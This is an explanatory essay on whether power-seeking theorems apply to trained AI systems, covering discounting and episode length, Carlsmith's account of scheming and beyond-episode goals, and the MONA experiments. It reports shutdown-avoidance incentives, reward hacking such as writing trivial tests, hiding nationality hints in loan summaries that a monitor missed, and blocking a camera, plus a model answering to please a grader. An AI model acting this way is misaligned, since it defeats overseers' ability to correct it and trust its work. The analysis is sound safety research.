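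This theorem requires very little foresight. The agent has to predict what it would do at the next step, and because it loses nothing by tampering, even a slight preference is enough to make it tamper. Patience matters when tampering involves a loss. Thornley proves that a patient agent will accept a loss now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses.

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ earns 1 point per step and expects someone to press the button k steps from now. Preventing this would save all the points from step k onwards, which are worth γᵏ/(1−γ) points now, so an optimal agent would give up to that many points now to prevent it.

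| γ | Button due in 10 steps | Button due in 100 steps | Button due in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 points | 0.0003 points | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 90 points | 37 points | 0.004 points |
| 0.999 | 990 points | 905 points | 368 points |

An agent that earns one point per step with γ = 0.9 would give up less than four points to prevent a shutdown ten steps away, and less than a hundredth of a point to prevent one a hundred steps away. With γ = 0.999, it would give up hundreds of points in either case. If the agent instead lost one point per step, it would give up the same amounts to ensure that the shutdown happened on schedule.

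## Whether the theorems' assumptions hold for trained systems

It is tempting to argue that a trained system is farsighted, that farsighted agents tend to seek power, and that this system will therefore seek power. The theorems support that conclusion only if five premises hold:

1. The policy is close to optimal for its training objective, or at least retargetable, so that changing the reward changes what it does.
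2. The discount factor used in training describes that objective.
3. The effective horizon, or the episode if there is no discount, is long compared with the delay before extra options pay off.
4. Shutdown and resources are states that the agent can affect within the episode.
5. The actual reward function is like "most" reward functions in the theorems' sense.

A γ close to 1 bears mainly on the length of the horizon, and in an episode that ends it doesn't settle even that.

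### Stopping or going on in a finite episode

In the earlier example, "stop" leads immediately to one permanent state, while "go on" leads through d intermediate states to a choice of three. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the process never ends, going on is optimal with probability 0.5 + 0.25γᵈ. The next case has no discount, and the episode ends after T steps.

Suppose first that the agent receives a reward at every step.

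1. Stopping earns x at each step, so its average reward is x.
2. If T is greater than d, going on earns the intermediate rewards y₁ to y_d, then M, the largest of the three permanent rewards, for the remaining T − d steps. Its average reward is Z = (y₁ + … + y_d)/T + (1 − d/T)M.
3. Z lies between 0 and 1 and x is uniform, so the probability that going on is optimal is again the average of Z. Each y averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4, which gives

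P(go on) = (d/T)/2 + 3(1 − d/T)/4 = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − d/T)

If T is d or less, the episode ends before the agent reaches any of the three permanent states, and the probability is 0.5.

If only the final state is rewarded, intermediate rewards don't affect the choice, and the agent compares x with M whenever T exceeds d. Each of the four permanent states is equally likely to be the best, so continuing is optimal with probability 0.75, however long the route.

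| Intermediate states, d | Endless process, γ = 0.999 | 1,000 steps, reward at every step | 1,000 steps, one final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 900 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a discount, the tendency to go on weakens gradually with distance. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, the tendency instead stays at full strength up to the last step and then disappears, so training gives full weight to outcomes within the episode and none to anything after it. The horizon also shrinks as the episode proceeds. With 50 steps left, an option 100 steps away is worth nothing, whereas a discounting agent in an endless process looks equally far ahead at every step.

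Turner and Tadepalli analyse a reward of this kind in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it depends only on the screen at step 1,000. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying, so an optimal policy leaves under most permutations of the reward. But the DQN algorithm explores too poorly to get out. When the reward depends on the items the player holds, no choice of item values makes DQN leave, so it isn't retargetable in this respect and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, because an algorithm has to find an outcome before a reward can steer it there.

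### Where γ = 1 misleads

The shutdown result of Turner and colleagues concerns the limit as γ approaches 1 in a process that never ends, where any finite delay becomes negligible. In an episode that ends, γ = 1 means only that rewards within the episode are not discounted. OpenAI trained InstructGPT at γ = 1 on responses of at most 1,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the longest responses take about 20 seconds to write, which is the same order of magnitude as the seven-second effective horizon of an Atari agent at γ = 0.99.

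The theorem also can't distinguish between policies if every episode leads to one shared "episode over" state. All policies then stay in that state forever and earn the same average reward, so they are all average-optimal. Applying the theorem requires giving each possible final state its own permanent copy with its own reward, which amounts to an outcome reward.

The options counted are then the different results the agent can leave at step T. Still being switched on does not count as a separate result unless the reward depends on it. If someone stops a coding agent at step 400 of 1,000, the final result is the code as it stood at step 400. Stopping reduces the agent's reward if the code was unfinished, but not if it already passed the tests.

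### Turner's later view of reward

Standard PPO code doesn't follow the gradient of the discounted return, and even a correct account of the training objective may not describe what the trained policy pursues. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that in policy-gradient methods such as PPO, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations need not be about reward.

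Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its responses to them. If the robot later learns how the button works, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because plans involving the button have never led to a reward. A robot that had come to value tidying might avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

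Training does select for policies that get a lot of reward, but *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is also the only red object in the environment, the policy may learn to seek red objects. Proofs that some algorithms converge to an optimal policy don't show that real agents will do so. The proofs require far more exploration than a real agent could survive, since trying every action would soon destroy it.

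Turner and Tadepalli note that they use "reward function" loosely when they treat it as a description of a trained agent's goals. Turner has since called reasoning about optimal policies misguided, but he maintains that the theorems may apply to goals that an agent represents internally and plans towards.

The objection is weaker for agents such as DQN, MuZero and TD-MPC2, which choose actions by comparing predicted rewards, so reward and γ both directly affect the choice.

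Language models raise a different difficulty because they have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. *Demand characteristics: a threat model for reward seeking* compares them to participants in a psychology experiment who guess what the experimenter wants. A model learns from its training text that reward models exist and what they tend to favour. If reasoning about what the grader will reward raises the model's score, training strengthens that reasoning. A language model may well have such thoughts for training to reinforce, whereas the robot never had any about the button. Turner acknowledges that starting from a pretrained language model makes a difference in ways his essay doesn't analyse.

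Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour. Researchers train copies of the model on invented documents that give them conflicting beliefs about what the grader rewards, then check whether the copies behave differently. OpenAI's account of the work gives an example from late in a model's training. The user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. This single case doesn't show how general the behaviour is. The researchers developed the document method because models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt.

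A reply to Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) takes a position in between. It suggests that OpenAI's o3 probably would not tamper with its own reward signal if it could, and that its goal in certain coding contexts is to "solve the task". But solving the task in this sense can include tampering with the test code, which is closer to what training rewards than to what people intended.

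The dispute affects which objective the theorems should describe. If a policy has learned to value tidy rooms, the relevant horizon is how far ahead it cares about them, and γ doesn't set that. The training γ and the episode length determine which consequences training could reinforce.

### Thorstad's objections

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes five objections to using the theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk. Thorstad's newer paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, includes revised versions of three of them.

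One objection is that the theorems show only that keeping options open is optimal for many reward functions, while the risk argument requires a wide range of agents to pursue power so strongly that they would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with almost anyone's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other things matter too. Seeking POWER can also be harmless, since POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve goals, including the goal of helping people. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

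Turner and colleagues concede much of this objection, and write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. The objection succeeds against the catastrophic conclusion, but is weaker against the narrower claim about shutdown, which would matter to anyone who relies on an off switch.

A second objection is that counting permutations reveals little about an actual agent. An agent that values shutdown above every other state will shut itself down, even if most permutations of its values would make it keep running. The count matters only if training could easily have produced the permuted values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* compares this to a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most permutations of the person's values favour a crime, but the person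 is no more likely to commit one.

Krakovna and Kramar offer a partial reply. They permute only the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training, because the training data leave those rewards open. For example, agents trained on CoinRun, the coin game mentioned earlier, went to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. But the reply still depends on the agent's goal being a random choice among those the data leave open, which is doubtful for a system that generalises well.

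The main question is therefore how well current systems generalise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the known failures involve mostly simple agents, and reports that GPT-4o, given the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model can recognise a bad plan when asked about it, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do hundreds of turns into a task, when nobody is asking it to assess its plan.

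Thorstad also argues that designers could easily remove the threat if the counting argument were sound. Replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. In the example of stopping or going on, suppose that "stop" leads to n states instead of one, that the agent can stay in any of them, and that only the final state earns a reward. The best of the n + 3 permanent states is equally likely to be any of them, so

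P(go on) = 3/(n + 3)

This is 0.75 with one stopping state, 0.5 with three and 0.03 with 97. If the count predicts behaviour, designers can make agents accept confinement by adding states. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, counting states is also a poor guide to how it would view shutdown.

A defender of the theorems can answer that the relevant count is of features the agent cares about. When Turner and Tadepalli let the reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* depend on the number of keys, swords, torches and amulets held, extra screens with the same items add nothing. The Dreamland objection then fails, but the prediction becomes much weaker. With a separate reward for each screen, the permutations that favour leaving the first room outnumber the others by a large factor. With rewards for items, and an algorithm able to explore three more rooms,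 the guarantee is only that at least as many settings lead the agent to leave as to stay. The strength of the tendency therefore depends on which features matter to the agent, which the theorems can't be used to determine.

The 2024 paper also objects that the theorems model agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too crude to weigh reasons against doing so, and that they leave out moral understanding. Retargetability partly addresses the first objection, because it covers any procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, however sophisticated its reasoning. It doesn't address the second, because an agent that reliably refuses to harm people, whatever else it is told to achieve, isn't retargetable towards harming them. Turner and Tadepalli list aligned agents and agents that can't be retargeted among the cases where their results are not concerning or don't apply.

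### Verdicts on three systems

The table shows whether the five premises hold for an Atari agent with γ = 0.99, a chat model trained on single responses, and a coding agent trained on runs that last many hours.

| Premise | Atari agent | Chat model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal or retargetable | on many games, but not where exploration is hard | retargetable among responses the original model might give | largely retargetable, but not optimal on hard tasks |
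| γ describes the objective | fairly well for DQN, less well for PPO | only within the response | only within the run |
| Horizon long enough | only for options seconds away | no | yes, for anything reachable during the run |
| Shutdown and resources within reach | only inside the game | no | depends on the training environment |
| Reward like most reward functions | no, but many scores favour survival anyway | no | no, but unfinished tasks favour staying on |

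For the Atari agent, losing the last life works like shutdown. The agent can avoid this, but it can't affect the computer it runs on. Its short horizon limits how much survival is worth to it. Suppose it earns one point a second, which is one every 15 decisions. At γ = 0.99, an endless future at this rate is worth about 6.7 points. An optimal agent would therefore give up the rest of a half-hour game, up to 1,800 points, for an immediate bonus of 7. At γ = 0.9999, the same future would be worth nearly 670 points.

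Counting reward functions isn't necessary here, because the actual score is known. An engineer can work out from the game's rules that the score favours survival, since most players have to stay alive to earn points.

The chat model's response ends before the text affects anything outside it, so the model can't gain resources or prevent a shutdown within the episode. The model is retargetable in the sense that training can favour one kind of response over another. But if the whole response is one action, this is retargetability over immediate actions, which Turner and Tadepalli consider less concerning than retargetability over final outcomes.

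The count gives a wrong prediction when applied to single responses, where the nearest thing to shutdown is the end marker. With about 128,000 tokens to choose from at each position, more than 99.999% of possible responses run to the length limit. If every permutation of the scores were equally likely, the best response would almost certainly be as long as possible. But raters want the model to stop once it has answered the question, and reward models learn this preference from their ratings.

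This conclusion applies only to this stage of training. A chat model may also have learned to describe or imitate long-term planning from human writing, and many models go through agent training as well.

The coding agent is the system with a long enough horizon. At 13 seconds per action, an eight-hour run contains about 2,200 actions. If a useful option takes 1,000 actions to reach, the example gives a probability of continuing of 0.75 with a single final reward and 0.64 with a reward at every step. The leading closed laboratories generally don't publish the length of their longest training episodes, so it is unclear how many systems fit this description.

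Whether the agent can affect shutdown depends on the environment. If every run ends at a time limit the agent can't change, no attempt can postpone shutdown, so training has no such behavior to reinforce. If the agent can change the limit, restart its own process or free memory by stopping other jobs, an attempt that does so may succeed where others fail. GRPO would then reinforce those actions along with everything else in that attempt.

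The incentive to avoid being stopped comes from the task itself. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 otherwise, and someone is about to stop the run before the code works. If the agent could prevent this and would then have a 60% chance of finishing, doing so would raise its expected reward from 0 to 0.6. The same is true of almost any unfinished task, so the argument doesn't depend on counting reward functions. Once the code passes, being stopped doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and the agent normally ends the run itself.

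Extra resources help the agent only by raising its chance of success. If that chance is already 95%, they can add at most 5 percentage points. However, at γ = 1, spending turns to acquire them doesn't reduce the agent's reward, as long as it stays within its limits. A run that gains administrator rights and then passes the tests earns the same reward as one that passes them directly.

Pass-or-fail rewards therefore produce many ties, which the word "most" obscures. If the four permanent states from earlier each independently have a 90% chance of counting as a pass, and reward comes only at the end, then going on is strictly better under about 10% of reward functions, stopping is strictly better under 0.1%, and the agent has no preference under the other 90%. The theorem holds here because going on is better far more often than it is worse, but in most cases the training reward gives no reason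 to choose either. The agent's choice then depends on habits and goals that the reward didn't determine.

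## Goals that reach past the training episode

A training reward can depend only on what happens before the update, but the trained model may still have goals about what happens afterwards. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests might have learned the goal of passing the tests today, or of keeping the software working for years. If both goals lead to the same code, they earn the same reward. A system trained on short episodes could therefore have the long horizon that the power-seeking argument requires.

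### Two meanings of "episode"

Engineers usually use "episode" to mean a natural unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls this the intuitive episode and contrasts it with the incentivized episode, the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring consequences. The incentivized episode can be much shorter than the whole training run, but it can't be longer. If training runs from January to the end of June, it can't exceed six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens after June.

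The incentivized episode can differ from what the engineer calls an episode. Suppose an agent makes one choice a day, and the engineer calls each day an episode. The agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the agent that acts the next day. If the algorithm credits each choice only with that day's points, the agent learns to take the 1 point, and the incentivized episode is a day. But if credit carries over between days with a discount factor of γ, giving is worth 10γ points, so the agent learns to give at any γ above 0.1, and the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

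Language model pretraining is another example. The model predicts existing text one token at a time and reuses its internal calculations at one token when it predicts later ones. Training adjusts those calculations to help the later predictions too, so the predictions are not entirely separate episodes.

The incentivized episode covers only consequences that have happened by the time of the update. A rater who foresees that a recipe will burn the cake can push a model to write better recipes, but Carlsmith doesn't count this as a longer episode, because what actually happens to the cake never affects the update. A model with a short incentivized episode may therefore still get rewards for thinking far ahead, if its rater also thinks far ahead.

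### Longer incentives from an outer loop

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether setting γ = 0 is enough to make a learner short-sighted. At each step, an agent either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 points and raises its reward at the next step by 1 point. Always cooperating averages 0 points per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. A discounting agent should cooperate if γ is above 0.5, so at γ = 0 it should defect.

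Simple policy-gradient learners with γ = 0 almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners in parallel and added population-based training, an outer loop that replaced the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth at regular intervals. Populations trained this way often learned to cooperate, although each learner's own updates still used γ = 0. Cooperation was more common in larger populations and when the outer loop ran more often.

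The outer loop scored learners by their reward on the latest step. A learner that cooperates steadily scores well because it benefits from its own cooperation on the previous step. To remove this advantage, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through different copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's cooperation went to another learner. The table shows the effect for one learner that always cooperates and one that always defects.

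| Arrangement | Latest reward of the cooperator | Latest reward of the defector | Learner that the outer loop copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stays in its own environment | 0 | −0.5 | cooperator |
| They swap environments at every step | −1 | 0.5 | defector |

Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners whose outer loop ran at every step, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

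Q-learning, the method on which DQN is based, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs at γ = 0, even without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action from experience. While the agent mostly cooperates, cooperating gives a reward of about 0, and while it mostly defects, defecting gives about −0.5. Mixing experience from both kinds of period can make cooperation look as good as defection, although defecting always gives a higher reward on the present step.

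Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts what users will click. With population-based training, its accuracy rose faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and its user base shifted faster. Swapping environments did not work well as a remedy in this case.

These are toy experiments, and the agent in the cooperation task had just one adjustable parameter, but they show that setting γ = 0 in the code doesn't guarantee a one-step incentive. A company that trained a chat model on single responses, but kept whichever version retained the most users over a month, would add a one-month outer loop. Carlsmith notes that such loops may apply much weaker pressure than gradient descent, since they choose among finished models instead of adjusting every parameter.

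### Why a goal might outlast the episode

Even if we know the incentivized episode exactly, a model could acquire what Carlsmith calls a beyond-episode goal, one that concerns results after the episode ends. His basic argument for expecting such goals is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn to want the problem solved even if that takes longer than five minutes.

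A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes may score equally well whether its goal is to collect coins in the next ten minutes or to collect as many as possible, ever. The model also might not measure time in minutes. It could learn to finish a job within 100 clicks, which might take a minute, or a month if the user keeps leaving the computer.

The main argument against models ending up with beyond-episode goals is that training penalizes these goals whenever they reduce reward. If the mathematics model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century, it fails the task. Developers can also create such conflicts deliberately. For example, they can let the coin collector give up coins now for more coins after the episode, then train against that choice.

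Training away a long-term goal works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this and has the goal of getting coins in the distant future may take coins now so that training doesn't change its goal. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later for itself or other AIs.

Training might produce long-range goals because a schemer may score better than a model with a flawed short-range goal. But gradient descent makes tiny changes, and each has to improve the reward. Making a model's curiosity slightly longer-term probably wouldn't turn it into a schemer. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family, and doubts that a tiny change to his brain could make him care mostly about the distant future. He doesn't rule it out, though, because intuitions about what small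 changes can do in a network with so many parameters are unreliable.

Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human-level, has coherent goals, understands its situation and was trained on long real-world tasks with standard methods. Such a model should be more likely to have a goal that extends past the training episode than to scheme, because scheming requires such a goal and several other things.

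The reward affects how strongly training discourages long-range goals. With a pass-or-fail reward and γ = 1, extra turns don't lower the reward, so training would discourage an agent from spending them on next month's work only if doing so sometimes made it fail the current task. A discount or a length penalty would discourage this every time.

### Episodes of a week or a month

In a June 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, used the length of training episodes to argue that catastrophic misalignment is not the default outcome. He accepts that flawed rewards could easily teach models to deceive people. But he doesn't expect developers to train on attempts that last a year, and suggests they might do reinforcement learning "over a week or a month at most". Those lengths are for a single attempt, and the whole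 training process can take longer.

Shah predicts that, by default, such a model would learn to exploit flaws in its reward wherever this raises its score at the end of the week. Taking over the world would serve a much longer-range goal, and he sees no strong reason to expect training to produce one. But he considers it plausible that deception learned on short tasks could generalise to long ones, because he knows of no argument that rules this out.

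A week is far longer than the agent runs in published training research, many of which are limited to around 50 turns. At 13 seconds per action, a week-long run would contain about 46,000 actions, and a month-long run about 200,000.

The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning on long tasks turns models into consequentialists, which choose actions for their results. In pretraining, the text is fixed, so a model gains nothing by steering it towards words that are easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, every action gets credit for its effect on the final reward. The longer the task, the more of an action's value lies in what it makes possible later, such as access to a server or a larger budget. If developers devote more of their compute to this training and use varied tasks that require general problem-solving, models may come to act for results in everything they do. Developers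 have an incentive to do this because people want AI that can pursue long projects.

This argument is convincing up to the end of the episode. If the episode ends on Friday, training will tend to reinforce an action on Monday that makes success on Friday more likely. But the argument doesn't explain why the model would develop goals about the following Monday, when no reward depends on what happens then. Such goals would have to come from generalisation, and Shah and his opponents disagree about how likely that is.

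Kim and colleagues found that agents trained on short tasks could often complete longer versions, which is some evidence that skills can generalise beyond the training horizon. But an agent that can plan a month ahead doesn't necessarily have any goal that takes that long to achieve.

Shah's argument also has a gap, because a limit on how long a model cares about results doesn't limit the harm it can do in that time. Carlsmith points out that a model seeking reward on month-long episodes would have an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if doing so paid off within the month. Shah's default is therefore reassuring only if seizing power would take longer than the episode to pay off.

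Carlsmith leans slightly towards thinking that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals more likely. Training on month-long episodes puts no more direct pressure on a model to care about the year five trillion than training on five-minute ones. But it would give the model more practice at reasoning about distant consequences, which it could then use to pursue a long-range goal. He also has a vague intuition, which he says he can't justify, that a model that cares about the next month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one that cares about the next five minutes.

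Developers could also try to teach long-range goals through short episodes. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year to score every attempt, but it could have someone judge each decision by its likely effect on that profit. The model might learn to pursue the profit itself, or only the judge's approval. Carlsmith thinks this method also raises the risk of scheming, partly because a judge who only predicts the results will find it harder to tell which long-range goal the model is learning. This method is also a problem for Shah's argument, because limiting each attempt to a week wouldn't restrict how far ahead the judge looks.

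Recent behaviour of long-running models fits both positions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model trained for long-running work often kept trying to get past restrictions where earlier models had stopped. This is evidence of persistence within a task. OpenAI describes the problem as unwanted actions in pursuit of the user's goal, and gives no example of the model sacrificing its task for something it wanted later. A better test of beyond-episode goals would force the model to choose between the two, although a schemer might recognise the test and choose the task.

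### How models value delayed money

To measure how language models weigh delayed outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 immediately and various other sums after one to 60 months. Its choices fit the hyperbolic curve 1/(1+kt), which gives the distant future more weight than ordinary exponential discounting does. Across models, those that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fit this curve more closely.

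*LLM economicus?* (2024) describes a similar experiment, in which models chose between up to $1,000 immediately and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. All the models preferred immediate money more strongly than people do. This is compatible with the GPT-4o result, because a hyperbolic curve can be steep or shallow depending on k.

A language model's choices between money now and money later are weak evidence of what it would pursue as an agent. The model never receives the money, and its answers may reflect the human writing about interest rates and impatience that it was trained on. We also can't infer the training γ from these choices. A chat model trained at γ = 1 on single responses can still steeply discount $1,000 paid next year, because γ applied to the tokens within a response, not to months.

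### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested what happens when developers deliberately shorten the horizon over which training optimises. Shah is the paper's senior author. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under MONA, the agent is trained to choose the action a in state s that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, as if γ were 0 between steps. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

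The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which this was possible:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It gets a small reward for valid, correct tests and a larger one for code that passes. It can cheat by writing tests that are too easy.
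- **Reviewing loans.** A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan based only on the rewritten version. Nationality predicts the rewarded decision perfectly, while income and expenses predict it 70% of the time. The model can cheat by hiding a hint about nationality in its summary.
- **Camera Dropbox.** An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both boxes, for 1 point each.

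In the two language-model environments, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards but differed in whether the reward for the second step also counted toward the first. In ordinary reinforcement learning it did, and the model learned to write easy tests because they made the code easier to write. For a problem about sorting a list, it repeated one test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA model wrote code that sorted the list.

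In the loan task, a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher by describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant had the nationality it was rewarded for rejecting. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, performance fell sharply for the ordinary model but not for the MONA model.

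*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures for that environment, using the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for agents trained with PPO.

| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | higher measured reward, worse code on independent tests | lower measured reward, better code on independent tests |
| Loans | above 0.4, using nationality | about 0.4, without using nationality |
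| Camera Dropbox | 91.5% cheating, 7.7% intended behaviour | 0.0% cheating, 99.9% intended behaviour |

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in Camera Dropbox from one step to the full 50. Longer horizons made cheating more common. When blocking the camera required moving more boxes, agents began to cheat only at longer horizons. In another test, they used MONA to train an agent that always cheated. It stopped cheating about as quickly as a new agent had learned the intended behaviour with MONA.

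A short horizon isn't enough if approval depends on real outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the overseer scored each summary by giving it to a separate, fixed model and checking whether that model made the rewarded decision. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, even though it was still optimising over only one step.

MONA's main drawback is that, almost by definition, it earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training, by as much as 0.6 points per application in the loan task. This loss is worth accepting when the extra reward comes from cheating, but MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a mistake to experts and turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think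 monitoring for cheating is a better first step.

MONA also needs a good overseer. In the original Camera Dropbox experiment, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. Heath replaced that policy with small classifiers that learned to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

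These experiments support the claim that long-horizon training rewards multi-step schemes, at least when the schemes succeed within the episode. They don't test for goals that extend beyond the episode. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only removes an incentive, and that a model with a strong character might pursue schemes that its training never rewarded. MONA's overseer resembles the judge in Carlsmith's example, who rewards decisions for their predicted effect on next year's profit. If the overseer consistently approves of actions that will bring benefits in a year, the agent might come to care about the following year, even though each update covers a single step.
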